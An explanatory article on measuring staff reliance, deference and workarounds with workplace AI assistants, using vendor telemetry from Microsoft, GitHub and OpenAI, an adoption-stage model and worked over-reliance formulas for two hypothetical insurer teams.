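# Measuring How Staff Work with AI Assistants Inside Organizations

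## What would an organization need to know about how its staff work with AI?

An AI assistant is a tool that uses a language model or another predictive model to advise staff, draft text or carry out tasks. Employers supply these tools for writing, programming, customer service and many other tasks. The tools record prompts, responses, edits, acceptances and approvals, with the time of each. These records are called interaction telemetry. Employers and researchers study them, together with surveys, interviews and the results of the work, to learn when people follow an AI's advice, overrule it or avoid using the AI. The subject draws on older research into automated machinery and office software, and on measurement theory from the social sciences.

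Suppose two employees of an insurer, Ana and Ben, answer customers' complaints with the same AI assistant. In one week each of them asks for 40 draft letters and presses "accept" 40 times, so their figures in a usage report are identical. Both copy the drafts into their email program, where Ana checks each one against the customer's policy and rewrites whatever is wrong, while Ben sends his unread. The insurer has good reason to care about this difference but can't see it in the usage report.

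### Reliance, deference and workarounds

Reliance is the degree to which a person lets an AI's output shape the work or decision. Ben relies on the assistant almost completely. Ana relies on it less, but still considerably, because her letters start from its wording.

Deference is narrower and means adopting the AI's answer in place of one's own differing judgment. If Ana believes that the insurer owes a customer a refund, reads a draft that refuses it and sends the draft anyway, she has deferred. Ben has not deferred in any of his 40 letters, because he never formed a view of his own. Anyone measuring deference therefore has to find out what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer, and the formulas depend on that initial judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from the outcome when the person's initial decision already agrees with the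 AI's advice.

Whether reliance is a fault depends on whether the AI was right. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, as Ben does when he sends out a draft with the wrong appeal deadline. Under-reliance is rejecting the AI when it is right, as Ana would if she changed a deadline the AI got right. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives a more serious example, a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis.

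Appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and keeping one's own answer when it is wrong. If all 40 drafts happened to be correct, Ben followed good advice 40 times, and counting right and wrong letters would reveal no problem. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, use a stricter definition from earlier research, which requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that standard, someone who accepts everything from an accurate system is merely complying. The stricter definition is closer to what the insurer wants to know, since some future draft will be wrong. It is also harder to apply, because the insurer can't test whether staff meet it during a week without wrong drafts.

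These terms all describe single decisions. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes over-reliance in a particular instance from overdependence, a lasting pattern in which the tool replaces a person's own judgment and learning. Either can occur without the other.

A workaround is a way of getting the job done that avoids the approved tool or defeats its intended use. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) describes call-center operators in insurance sales who typed dummy data into compulsory fields because the system would not otherwise give them a price. If Ana and Ben's employer made staff tick a box marked "reviewed" and Ben ticked it without reading, that would also be a workaround. So would pasting complaints into a chatbot on his own phone. The chatbot would be an example of shadow AI, which means AI tools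 that staff use for work without the employer's approval or knowledge. Alter says workarounds may be entirely ethical, questionable or fraudulent, and some are the only way to serve the customer.

### Why trust, use, reliance and performance come apart

Whether staff trust a tool, whether they use it, and whether it works are different questions, though people easily confuse them in conversation. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Use is an activity, which *Reconceptualizing System Usage* (Burton-Jones and Straub, 2006) defines as a user's employment of one or more features of a system to perform a task. Reliance is a behavior, and performance is a result.

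Lee and See explain the gap between trust and reliance with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior only as far as circumstances allow. A machine operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, Lee (2026), a different Lee, describes the opposite case, in which users report low trust but still follow an AI's recommendations because they are short of time or their organization expects it. Ben might trust an AI less after an embarrassing error but rely on it more that same month because his caseload has doubled. A trust score alone therefore cannot establish good judgment, and *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) gives the same caution about the questionnaires that produce such scores.

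Use and reliance can also diverge. Ana might start asking the assistant for a second opinion on letters she has already written and discard most of its suggestions, so her use rises while her reliance falls. Ben might learn to get a finished letter from one prompt instead of five, so his use falls while he relies on the assistant as much as ever, or more. Burton-Jones and Straub call a single figure for the whole activity, such as hours of use, a lean measure. Rich measures also capture which features people use, how they engage with them, or which tasks they use them for. They argue that "appropriate use" is not a measure of use, because it compares use with an outside standard.

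Performance depends on the quality of the AI, the skill of the person and the difficulty of the work, so it can change even when the person works the same way. An upgrade to the assistant would improve Ben's letters even if he still read none of them. Performance can also rise as trust falls. For example, after Ana catches a serious error, she trusts the assistant less, checks its work more carefully and sends better letters. Burton-Jones and Straub note that research on earlier office systems linked heavier use to better performance, worse performance and no change in performance.

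### Four sources of evidence

Surveys can reach the whole staff at little cost, and they are the most direct way to ask about trust or about tools the employer does not supply. But the answers depend on memory and candor. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) lists recall error and social desirability (the wish to give answers that reflect well on oneself) among the limits of its own data, and recommends comparing such data with system logs.

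A larger sample does not fix this. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use height to explain why in *Measurement and Fairness*. Measurements with a ruler tend to err in both directions, so their average approaches the true height as more are taken. On dating websites, people overstate their height, so the average stays too high no matter how many reports are included. The choice of respondent also matters. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares a European survey of firms, answered by technology managers, with a survey of workers interviewed face to face. Informal use that employees start on their own may appear only in the worker survey.

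Interviews and observation are better for learning why staff use AI as they do. An interviewer can ask Ana to go through one letter line by line, and an observer can notice the policy document open beside the draft. But these methods usually cover few people, and the evidence depends on the interviewer's or observer's judgment. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams in a software organization, one staff member conducted every interview by video call, each lasting roughly 10 to 30 minutes. The interviews had no separate audio recording, the notes sometimes condensed the answers, and respondents could not correct the summaries. People may also choose their words carefully when a colleague interviews them on the employer's behalf.

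Work outcomes are the sales, error rates, complaints and completion times that many organizations already track. They matter most in the end, but each has many causes. For example, an organization can't tell from a correct letter alone whether Ana fixed the assistant's draft or the draft was already right. Some outcomes also arrive late. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the consequences of advice or a plan may take days or weeks to unfold.

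Interaction telemetry records every use of the approved tool without asking staff anything. Dumais, Jeffries and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding User Behavior Through Log Data and Analysis*, describe behavioral logs as "traces of human behavior seen through the lenses of sensors". Here the only sensor is the approved tool, so the logs miss what Ben does on his phone and all of Ana's corrections, which she makes in her email program.

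To tell Ana from Ben, the insurer would need five facts about each letter, and no source supplies them all.

| Fact | Surveys | Interviews and observation | Work outcomes | Interaction telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person use AI? | As far as they remember and admit it | Yes, for the few cases discussed or watched | No | Yes, in the approved tool only |
| What did they think before seeing the output? | Rarely | Sometimes, if someone asks at the time | No | Only if the tool asks for an answer first |
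| Was the output right? | Their opinion | Their opinion, or an expert observer's | Sometimes, and late | Not without an outside check |
| What did they do with it? | In general terms | Yes, for a few cases | The finished product only | Only the steps inside the tool |
| Why? | In their own brief account | In more depth, with follow-up questions | No | No |

Researchers often combine sources for this reason. *When Less Is More* (2026) combines the full text of every query a firm's employees typed with personnel records and sales data, month by month. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025), a study at Microsoft, pairs people's own reports of how often they use generative AI with telemetry from those who agreed to share it. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), the researchers used the search log of a human-resources tool to inform a survey,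 then used the survey, which had only 25 respondents, to help refine their interview questions.

The insurer may not need any of these facts about Ana and Ben by name. It may be able to decide whether to offer training by looking only at cohorts. A cohort is a group of staff, such as a team or a rollout wave, that the organization reports on only as a whole.

### Proxies, construct validity and reactivity

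A proxy is a recorded measure that stands in for something that can't be recorded directly. Jacobs and Wallach discuss income as a common proxy for social standing. Income is convenient and often informative, but a student from a rich family and a night cleaner may earn the same despite differing in social standing. The insurer's count of accepted drafts is a similarly flawed proxy for reliance, because two employees with the same count may rely on the AI to different degrees.

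Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. *2.3.4 Incomplete*, a section of Matthew Salganik's *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research with digital data, describes two hypothetical studies that claim to show that intelligent people earn more. One compares scores on an established reasoning test with tax returns. The other finds that Twitter users who write longer words mention luxury brards more often. Even a trillion tweets would not make the second study more convincing. Salganik advises restating a result in terms of the data behind it. In a study of AI use, "Ana and Ben rely on AI equally" might become "Ana and Ben each pressed a button 40 times", which makes it clear that the count may not measure reliance.

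People who dispute such a figure may be objecting to different things. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate the broad idea, its explicit definition, the instrument and the resulting measurement. For the insurer, these would be the everyday notion of leaning on AI, the definition of reliance given above, the rule "count the accepted drafts", and the number 40. A manager who calls 40 misleading may be objecting to the definition, which is a question about what the organization values, or to the counting rule, which is a technical matter.

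Reactivity, also called the Hawthorne effect, is a change in behavior caused by being observed. An employee who learns that their manager counts edits can change one comma in every draft to raise the count. Records that people have forgotten about or never knew of are less affected, but Bit by Bit's *2.3.3 Nonreactive* warns that even these don't directly reflect attitudes. It quotes an interviewee who had problems like anyone else but did not put them on Facebook. The same ideas apply to sociometric badges, sensors that office workers wore around their necks to record proximity, facing direction, movement and features of speech, but not words.

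### Events on a screen and judgment

The hardest problem is inferring people's judgment from events on a screen, and it remains even if the telemetry is complete and nobody reacts to it. In *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, Ru (2026) lists possible explanations for the same recorded acceptance of AI output: high trust, time pressure, a careful check, agreement with a view the person already held, a task of little value, or no independent judgment at all. Frequent checking is just as ambiguous, since it can come from distrust, high stakes, professional norms or habit. Ru concludes that logs can describe the process reliably, but that claims about the person's state of mind need support from other evidence.

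Ru also distinguishes carrying out a step from governing it, which means setting the goal, choosing the criteria and deciding when to stop. Ana could let the assistant write every sentence and still govern the letter. A colleague could type every word herself after the assistant had wrongly persuaded her that the complaint was about a late payment rather than an incorrect one. Comparing the draft with the final text would make Ana look more reliant than her colleague.

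Usage logs also miss the checking and thinking that happen between recorded events. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. At the time, Copilot's telemetry recorded only when a suggestion appeared and when the programmer accepted it, rejected it or browsed for another. Acceptance can even come before judgment, because some programmers accept a suggestion to read it with the usual color highlighting, or accept several lines and then evaluate them together. To learn what happened between events, the researchers had 21 programmers watch recordings of their own sessions and label what they were doing in each stretch. An ordinary employer has only the timestamps, which can't distinguish twenty minutes that Ana spends with the customer's policy from twenty minutes that Ben spends at lunch.

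## What do AI usage logs and dashboards record today?

How much of a letter's history the employer sees depends on the product. Suppose the insurer uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The table follows one of Ana's letters from complaint to reply, using the counting rules in Microsoft's documentation.

| Step | What the usage figures gain |
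|---|---|
| Ana reads the complaint | Nothing |
| She opens the Copilot pane in Word | Nothing, because opening the pane does not count as use |
| She types a request for a draft and submits it | One dated action, "draft Word document" |
| She reads the draft | Nothing |
| She tells Copilot to rewrite the second paragraph | One dated action, "rewrite text" |
| She compares the appeal deadline with the customer's policy and asks a colleague about the refund | Nothing |
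| She copies the text into her email program and corrects it there | Nothing |
| She clicks the thumbs-up button under the response | One positive rating |
| She sends the letter | One ordinary email, if she uses Outlook |

The letter adds two actions to Ana's total, and would add two to Ben's if he sent the rewritten draft unread. An earlier edition of Microsoft's dashboard documentation stated this limit for one metric, which counted the initial prompt but not what the user did next, such as inserting the drafted text into an email.

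Microsoft counts some reading as Copilot use. When Copilot summarizes a document or meeting automatically, Microsoft records an action only if the employee looks at the result, for example by expanding the summary. Since December 2025, viewing certain AI-written meeting notes has also been enough to make someone an active user. A recorded action can therefore be a request for a difficult letter or a glance at some notes.

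Employers can often get more detailed records than these counts. Microsoft keeps an audit log of Copilot interactions for security and legal purposes, and OpenAI provides raw logs of ChatGPT conversations through a separate compliance service. Microsoft warns that totals calculated from its audit log may not match its usage reports, so the insurer should not switch between the two halfway through a study. The full text of Ana's chats would show what she asked and what she received, but not her conversation with the colleague or, unless she pasted the policy into the chat, her check of the deadline.

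### Active, habitual and power users

Microsoft defines an active Copilot user as an employee who has performed at least one intentional action in the previous 28 days, so a single prompt keeps someone in the count for four weeks. Analysts who want a stricter measure can use a separate Microsoft adoption report, which offers three definitions, including one that requires an active day in every week. An "active user rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

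Microsoft's *Copilot Usage Segments*, a guide for analysts, sorts people with access into five groups according to their last twelve weeks:

- A power user averages at least 15 actions a week and has used Copilot in at least 9 of the 12 weeks.
- A habitual user has used it in at least 9 of the 12 weeks but falls short of that volume.
- A novice user averages at least one action a week without meeting the nine-week rule.
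- A low user has taken at least one action in the period.
- A non-user has taken none.

The nine-week rule is based on research in which habits took an average of 66 days to form, and the three spare weeks allow for holidays and other breaks. Microsoft also reports that consistent users are less likely to stop using Copilot, and that they use more features than people who use it heavily but irregularly.

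These rules can produce odd rankings. An employee who asks one question a week for nine weeks counts as a habitual user after only nine prompts, while a colleague who sends 50 prompts a week for eight weeks and then takes a month's leave counts as a novice after 400. This ranking makes sense for predicting who will still be using Copilot next year, but it is a poor measure of whose work depends on it now.

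Ana and Ben are both power users, with 40 drafts a week each. For organizations where most staff already qualify, Microsoft suggests a stricter definition, in which a power user averages 50 actions a week. Under that definition, Ana and Ben would both be habitual users, though their usage hasn't changed. Microsoft added a power-user view to the dashboard in August 2026, according to its *Power user insights in Copilot dashboard* (2026).

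The dashboard also converts actions into time and money. Microsoft counts each search, summary or piece of writing as six minutes of "assisted" time, and values an hour at $72 unless the employer enters another rate. Ana and Ben each produce 40 drafts a week, so the dashboard credits each of them with four hours, or $288. The six minutes for writing come from a study in which 147 office workers drafted a blog post that much faster with Copilot. Microsoft calls the result a broad estimate. The formula also counts every rewrite as another writing action. If Ana needed four rewrites per letter, her assisted time would rise from 4 hours a week to 20, even though the extra attempts might be slowing her down.

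Usage figures sometimes change because the vendor's counting changes. Microsoft acknowledges that it undercounted email drafts and email summaries from June 2025 until February 18, 2026. An insurer that trained its staff that February could easily have credited the training with an increase that came from Microsoft fixing the count.

### What GitHub counts as acceptance

GitHub Copilot records more than it did when Mozannar and colleagues studied programmers' sessions in 2022. GitHub reports three main counts for each user. Interactions are prompts that the user deliberately sends, and generations are distinct pieces of output. One prompt that returns three blocks of code therefore adds one interaction and three generations. Acceptances are uses of a built-in command such as "apply to file", "insert at cursor" or the Copy button.

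GitHub's *Reconciling Copilot usage metrics across dashboards, APIs, and reports* gives the formula:

acceptance rate = acceptances ÷ generations

Suppose Carla, a programmer at the insurer, asks for a function, receives three alternative code blocks and wants only one. If she clicks that block's Copy button, her acceptance rate for the prompt is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%. If she selects the block and presses Ctrl+C instead, the rate is 0%, because GitHub does not count the operating system's copy command. The rate is the same whether she then pastes the code unchanged, rewrites it or throws it away.

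GitHub suggests using acceptance-rate trends to judge whether developers trust Copilot's output. The rate is weak evidence of trust because it depends on how many alternatives Copilot offers and which copying method people prefer. Some programmers in Mozannar's study also accepted suggestions in order to read them.

Agents make acceptance rate a worse measure. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, such as editing a series of files, often without asking the user to accept each change. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* includes a sample record in which an agent adds 2,342 lines and deletes 947. The record's two entries contain 357 generations and no acceptances, so the formula gives an acceptance rate of zero despite these edits. GitHub counts agents' edits under a separate heading, and anyone calculating an acceptance rate should leave them out.

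Since May 2026, GitHub has also sorted users by the kinds of tool they use (GitHub, *Copilot usage metrics API adds cohorts for AI adoption*, 2026). A tool counts if the person used it on at least two of the last 28 days. Phase 1 covers code suggestions and agents' edits in the programming editor. Phase 2 adds one of GitHub's own agent tools, which work from the command line, on GitHub's servers or as code reviewers. Phase 3 requires two or more of these agent tools, or the separate Copilot app. Everyone else is a "passive user", including someone who spends all day asking Copilot questions and copying code from its answers.

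GitHub's dashboard then compares the groups by pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before merging them into the shared code. Its "adoption multiplier" divides the average number of merged pull requests per engaged user (Phases 1 to 3) by the average per passive user. GitHub describes this as the potential lift from becoming a more engaged user, but the comparison can't show that engagement causes the difference, because busy programmers may use more tools. The definitions are also circular, because when a company sets Copilot to review every pull request automatically, GitHub counts those reviews as engagement by the person who opened the request. A programmer who never uses Copilot can therefore reach Phase 2 by opening two pull requests on different days. The multiplier would then partly compare people who open pull requests with people who don't.

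Coverage is also uneven. If Carla turns off telemetry in her editor, GitHub's servers may still count her as active, but most of the detail about what she did is lost. Usage of Copilot Chat on GitHub's website is missing. According to GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026), the command-line tool always reported zero suggested lines until July 2026.

### Tasks and outcomes in OpenAI's analytics

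OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise workspace analytics guide* (2026), updated in September, arranges the main figures as a funnel, from seats the company has bought to seats assigned, seats in use and people active each week. OpenAI defines power users as those in the top 20% by number of messages who have also used at least three tools. Because the message criterion is a ranking, doubling everyone's messages would create no new power users, but it could create many under Microsoft's fixed threshold.

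A feature called Task Insights groups usage by the kind of work people are doing, so the insurer might learn that its complaints team mostly drafts letters while its lawyers mostly summarize. It reports only aggregates and does not show managers individual prompts. Microsoft sorts its chat prompts into broader categories, which are "ask and find", "catch up", "draft and brainstorm" and other. Automatic classifiers assign such categories and mislabel some conversations, but an employer can still learn more from the categories than from a count of messages.

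There is less data linking usage to outcomes. OpenAI offers a survey with fixed questions. According to Worklytics, a company that sells workplace analytics, the survey asks staff how ChatGPT affects their productivity, how many hours it saves them and whether it improves their work. The guide also recommends comparing periods of two to four weeks before and after a change such as a training session. Its example result is an increase in a team's weekly activity, which measures how much the team uses ChatGPT rather than the quality of its work. To find out whether letters written with AI lead to fewer reopened complaints, the insurer would have to combine the usage data with its own case files.

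OpenAI also measures depth of use by output tokens, the fragments of text that a language model generates, though it calls this measure a proxy. Its paper *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top 10% of firms by AI usage generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms. Long answers and repeated failures also produce tokens, so an employer that ranked staff by token count would reward both. CFO Dive reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has proposed counting successfully completed tasks and their cost instead of seats and active users. For the complaints team, someone would first have to decide which letters were successful, and that requires a check from outside the telemetry.

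### Young's adoption telemetry

All these dashboards show how much people use AI, and some also show what they use it for. In *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), Damon Young of the firm PolyWise Partners tries to measure how far a group has got in changing the way it works. Young takes the idea of stages from change management, the practice of guiding staff through new ways of working. Change managers usually assess progress with surveys and expert judgment, but Young calculates it from logs and calls the method adoption telemetry.

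His model has five stages: Notice, Attempt, Navigate, Transform and Embed. Their initials spell NANTE, the word for "walk" in Twi, a Ghanaian language.

| Stage | Question about the user | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Do they know the tool exists and applies to them? | Has access but no recorded activity |
| Attempt | Have they tried it? | At least one use |
| Navigate | Has use become recurrent? | Active in at least 3 different weeks |
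| Transform | Has the shape of their work changed? | At least 6 active weeks, at least 60% of sessions with 12 or more turns, and at least 55% of tasks successful |
| Embed | Would losing the tool disrupt their output? | Meets the Transform rule and has been active in at least 90% of weeks since first use |

Each person goes into the most advanced stage whose criteria they meet. The method needs a list of everyone with access, because people who never open the tool generate no log events. Even with that list, someone who has never heard of the tool looks the same in the data as someone who has decided not to use it.

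Young reports results only for cohorts. He argues that adoption is a property of a group, and that scoring individuals would turn the method into surveillance and damage the trust that honest data depends on. The software assigns each user a stage but publishes only the distribution of stages. The proposed minimum is 50 users and 60 days after rollout, so a complaints team of twelve would get no result. Commercial products are less strict. GitHub's per-user reports give each person's username and adoption phase. Microsoft's usage report hides names by default, but administrators can reveal them. Microsoft's *Data export public preview for Copilot metrics in the Copilot dashboard* (2025) describes weekly figures for each user under a coded identifier.

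The next step is to find where a cohort stalls. At the first two boundaries, from Notice to Attempt and from Attempt to Navigate, Young treats progress by at least 90% of people as healthy and by less than 80% as failing. At the two deeper boundaries a cohort fails only if less than 1% progress, because monitoring data he cites found that only about 2% of AI users reach consistently embedded use. The software also flags four patterns:

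- A shallow plateau is steady use by most people in sessions that never get longer.
- Champion dependency means that a few people account for most of the activity. The test is a Gini coefficient above 0.5, on a scale where 0 means everyone is equally active and values near 1 mean one person does almost everything.
- Usage regression is a fall to below 40% of the cohort's earlier rate of use.
- Low task success describes people who attempt long, multi-step work and mostly fail.

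Each diagnosis leads to a different response. A shallow plateau calls for redesigning the workflow, for instance, and low task success calls for coaching.

Young tested the method on six simulated cohorts, each with 167 users observed for 149 days. One was healthy, and he gave each of the others a different problem. The software received only the events and the list of users, and it recovered the intended diagnosis every time. In both the healthy cohort and the shallow one, at least 98% of people became recurrent users, so a chart of active users would barely distinguish them. But 25.1% of the healthy cohort reached Transform or Embed, and nobody in the shallow cohort did.

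The test also showed that a single score can hide differences in how cohorts use AI. Young weights the five stages 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 and averages them. A cohort that used the AI successfully but superficially scored 49.9, and so did one that attempted demanding work and mostly failed. He therefore always reports the score with the distribution, the stall point and the flags.

This experiment shows that a computer can derive the stages from a log, but not that real people whom the rules place in Transform have changed how they work. Young acknowledges this. He developed the simulated problems and the thresholds together, so the software was looking for patterns he had designed it to find. A proper test would classify real cohorts, then observe over the following months whether their work practices changed as predicted and whether the recommended responses helped.

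The twelve-turn rule in particular seems unreliable. Young concedes that a long session can mean deep work or a user who is stuck. Short sessions are ambiguous too. Ana and Ben get usable letters in one or two turns, so both would remain in Navigate however much the assistant had changed their jobs. The insurer might not be able to apply the rules for the deeper stages at all, because the usage exports for ordinary office assistants contain no task outcomes. The Transform rule requires those outcomes, and Embed depends on the Transform rule.

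### Falling use when agents work unattended

NANTE assumes that a person starts each exchange. That assumption is increasingly wrong for agents, because staff can set one up to run on a schedule or whenever a new case arrives. As these agents work better, staff need to prompt them less.

Staff may send fewer prompts because they have delegated work to an agent or because they have lost interest in the tool. Take two hypothetical complaints departments that each sent 400 prompts a week in January and 40 in June. In the first, an agent now drafts a reply to each complaint as it arrives, and staff handle only the difficult ones. In the second, staff grew tired of correcting bad drafts and went back to their old templates. Young's software would flag usage regression in both and recommend visible support from leadership, which would not help the first department. He treats this as a limit of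 the method and says a fully delegated process may need a different instrument. GitHub's advice on reading its dashboard has the same gap. It lists configuration problems and reduced interest as causes of a sharp fall in daily users, but does not mention delegation.

Other fields in the log can help separate the two departments.

| Field | After successful delegation | After abandonment | Main weakness |
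|---|---|---|---|
| Human prompts and active users | Fall | Fall | Cannot distinguish them |
| Agent runs, with what started each one | Hold steady or rise | Fall | A forgotten schedule keeps running |
| Automated calls per human prompt | Rise | Little change | Also rise when an agent repeats a failing step |
| Credits or tokens consumed | Hold steady or rise | Fall | Wasted work costs money too |
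| Agent work that reaches the final product | Holds steady or rises | Falls | May have gone through unchecked |
| What happened to each piece of agent work | Mostly completed or accepted | Mostly overridden or abandoned | Many systems do not record it |

GitHub supplies several of these. For its command-line tool, it reports users' prompts separately from total requests, which include the agent's automatic follow-up calls. It also counts the pull requests that its cloud agent creates and how many of them the company merges. If Carla's team sends fewer prompts but merges more of the agent's pull requests, abandonment is unlikely to explain the drop in prompts. GitHub's count of jobs for outside vendors' agents is less helpful because it includes only jobs that a user starts. Microsoft's definition of an active agent user has a similar limit, because it covers only people who ask the agent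 a question and receive a response.

Spending is the easiest of these figures to obtain, but few are harder to interpret. OpenAI tells administrators that a growing bill could reflect waste, productive experimentation or a workflow that is becoming essential to the business.

The last row of the table comes from Young, who proposes recording a "disposition" for every piece of agent work: completed without review, reviewed and accepted, overridden by a person, escalated to a person, or abandoned partway. In the first complaints department, most runs would be completed without review or accepted, and the difficult cases would be escalated. In the second, overrides and abandoned runs would accumulate before activity fell.

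Dispositions would also reveal what Young calls rubber-stamping, which looks like success in the other fields. Suppose the first department has to approve every letter but gradually stops reading them. Runs, completions and sent letters would stay high and prompts would stay low, and Young notes that his present method would score this favorably. To detect it, the log has to separate "reviewed and accepted" from "completed without review", and the insurer has to say which its process requires. Even then, a click on "approve" does not prove that anyone read the letter.

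Young has not built this part because he found no published figures on how often each outcome occurs at work, and a simulation using invented figures would only have tested his own assumptions. Overrides are also hard to record because the software has to link a person's later action to the agent's earlier output. It cannot do this for the corrections Ana makes in her email program.

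## How can reliance and deference be calculated from a record?

Most experiments on reliance use a two-stage design, in which a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance in April 2026 and found that participants in 20 of them answered before seeing the advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), for example, participants judged whether a review was genuine or deceptive, saw a model's prediction and judged the same review again. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the approach to older research on how people take advice from other people.

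The insurer could use the same design for complaints. Before showing its recommendation, the assistant would ask Ana whether to refund the customer in full, refund part of the money, refuse, or refer the case to a specialist. An expert would later work out which answer was correct. The record of each decision would have four entries: Ana's first answer, the AI's advice, Ana's final answer and the correct answer.

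### The basic formulas

The simplest measure needs only the advice and the final answer:

agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all decisions

This counts a decision as agreement even if Ana had already reached the same answer by herself. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases where the person and the AI start out disagreeing. The switch rate has the same restriction:

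switch rate = switches to the AI's answer ÷ decisions with initial disagreement

The switch rate comes closest of these measures to deference, because in every switch a person replaces their own differing judgment with the AI's answer. It doesn't show whether the AI convinced Ana or she gave in while still thinking she was right, so the insurer would have to ask her.

Some answers are amounts rather than choices, and people can move part of the way toward the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

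weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

If Ana would offer a customer $100 in compensation, the AI recommends $200 and she settles on $150, her weight of advice is 50 ÷ 100, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. The formula is undefined when Ana and the AI start with the same figure, because it divides by zero, and it can give extreme values when their figures are close. If the AI had recommended $102 and Ana had settled on $110 for reasons of her own, her weight would be 5. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix.

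Agreement, switching and weight of advice all ignore whether the AI was right. In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that take this into account, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* reproduces their definitions:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's correct answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = correct first answers that the person kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

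You need both numbers to describe an employee's reliance. An employee who always switches scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and an employee who never switches scores the reverse.

### Two teams with the same agreement rate

In a hypothetical example, two complaints teams each make 200 decisions with the same assistant. Each team is right in 140 cases (70%) before seeing any advice, and the AI is right in 160 (80%). When the person and the AI are both wrong, their answers differ. Anyone who does not follow the AI keeps their first answer.

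| Before the advice | Cases | Team A ends with the AI's answer | Team B ends with the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 40 | 28 | 36 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 200 | 170 | 170 |

The formulas give these results:

| Measure | Team A | Team B | Needs the first answer? | Needs the correct answer? |
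|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 170 ÷ 200 = 85% | 170 ÷ 200 = 85% | No | No |
| Switch rate | 50 ÷ 80 = 62.5% | 50 ÷ 80 = 62.5% | Yes | No |
| Final accuracy | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% | 176 ÷ 200 = 88% | No | Yes |
| Relative AI reliance | 28 ÷ 40 = 70% | 36 ÷ 40 = 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 20 ÷ 20 = 100% | Yes | Yes |

Team B gets 16 more letters right than Team A, but a manager could not tell this from the agreement rate, or even from the switch rate, which takes more effort to collect. Team A does no better than the AI would have done alone, because its members corrected the AI's mistakes in 12 letters and rejected its correct answer in 12 others.

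Each of these percentages is calculated from only some of the 200 cases. Team A's relative self-reliance of 60% comes from 20 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 78%. That is precise enough to distinguish Team A from Team B but not nearly enough to score individuals, since an employee who handled 20 complaints would meet only about two cases of this kind.

Pooling beginners and experts is also a problem, because relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance may then describe largely different people. Beginners are often wrong at first, so they supply most of the cases for relative AI reliance, while experts, who are usually right at first, supply most of the cases for relative self-reliance. Calculating both figures separately for beginners and experts avoids this, but leaves even fewer cases in each group.

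### Competing formulas for over-reliance

Researchers calculate over-reliance with several different formulas. All of the following rates describe Team A:

- 10%, if the insurer divides the 8 harmful switches by all 80 initial disagreements, as in Raees and Papangelis's appendix.
- 40%, if it divides the same 8 switches by the 20 cases where the person was right and the AI wrong. This is 100% minus relative self-reliance.
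- 55%, if it divides all 22 cases where someone followed wrong advice by all 40 cases of wrong advice. Lee calls this measure "accept-on-wrong".

For Team B, the same formulas give 0%, 0% and 35%. Lee's figure is higher because it includes the 14 cases where someone swapped one wrong answer for another. Those cases should count if the insurer wants to know how often people accept bad advice, but not if it wants to know how often that advice made a letter worse.

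The labels are as inconsistent as the formulas. When a person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, some researchers call it "appropriate reliance" and others "correct AI reliance". A third group, which studies how far technology dominates its users, calls it "beneficial over-reliance", as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows in a table. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten followed the first approach, ten the second and two the third. An employer comparing its own over-reliance rate with a published one should therefore first check how each rate defines its numerator and denominator.

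For organizations that cannot ask staff for a first answer, Lee offers a useful alternative called the reliance slope:

reliance slope = share of correct advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

Team A follows 148 of 160 correct recommendations (92.5%) and 22 of 40 wrong ones (55%), so its slope, the difference between the two rates, is 37.5 percentage points. Team B follows 97.5% of correct recommendations and 35% of wrong ones, so its slope is 62.5 points. Someone who accepts everything has a slope of zero, however accurate the AI is. The slope distinguishes the two teams and requires only the advice, the final answer and the correct answer. But it also rises when people agree with correct advice they didn't need.

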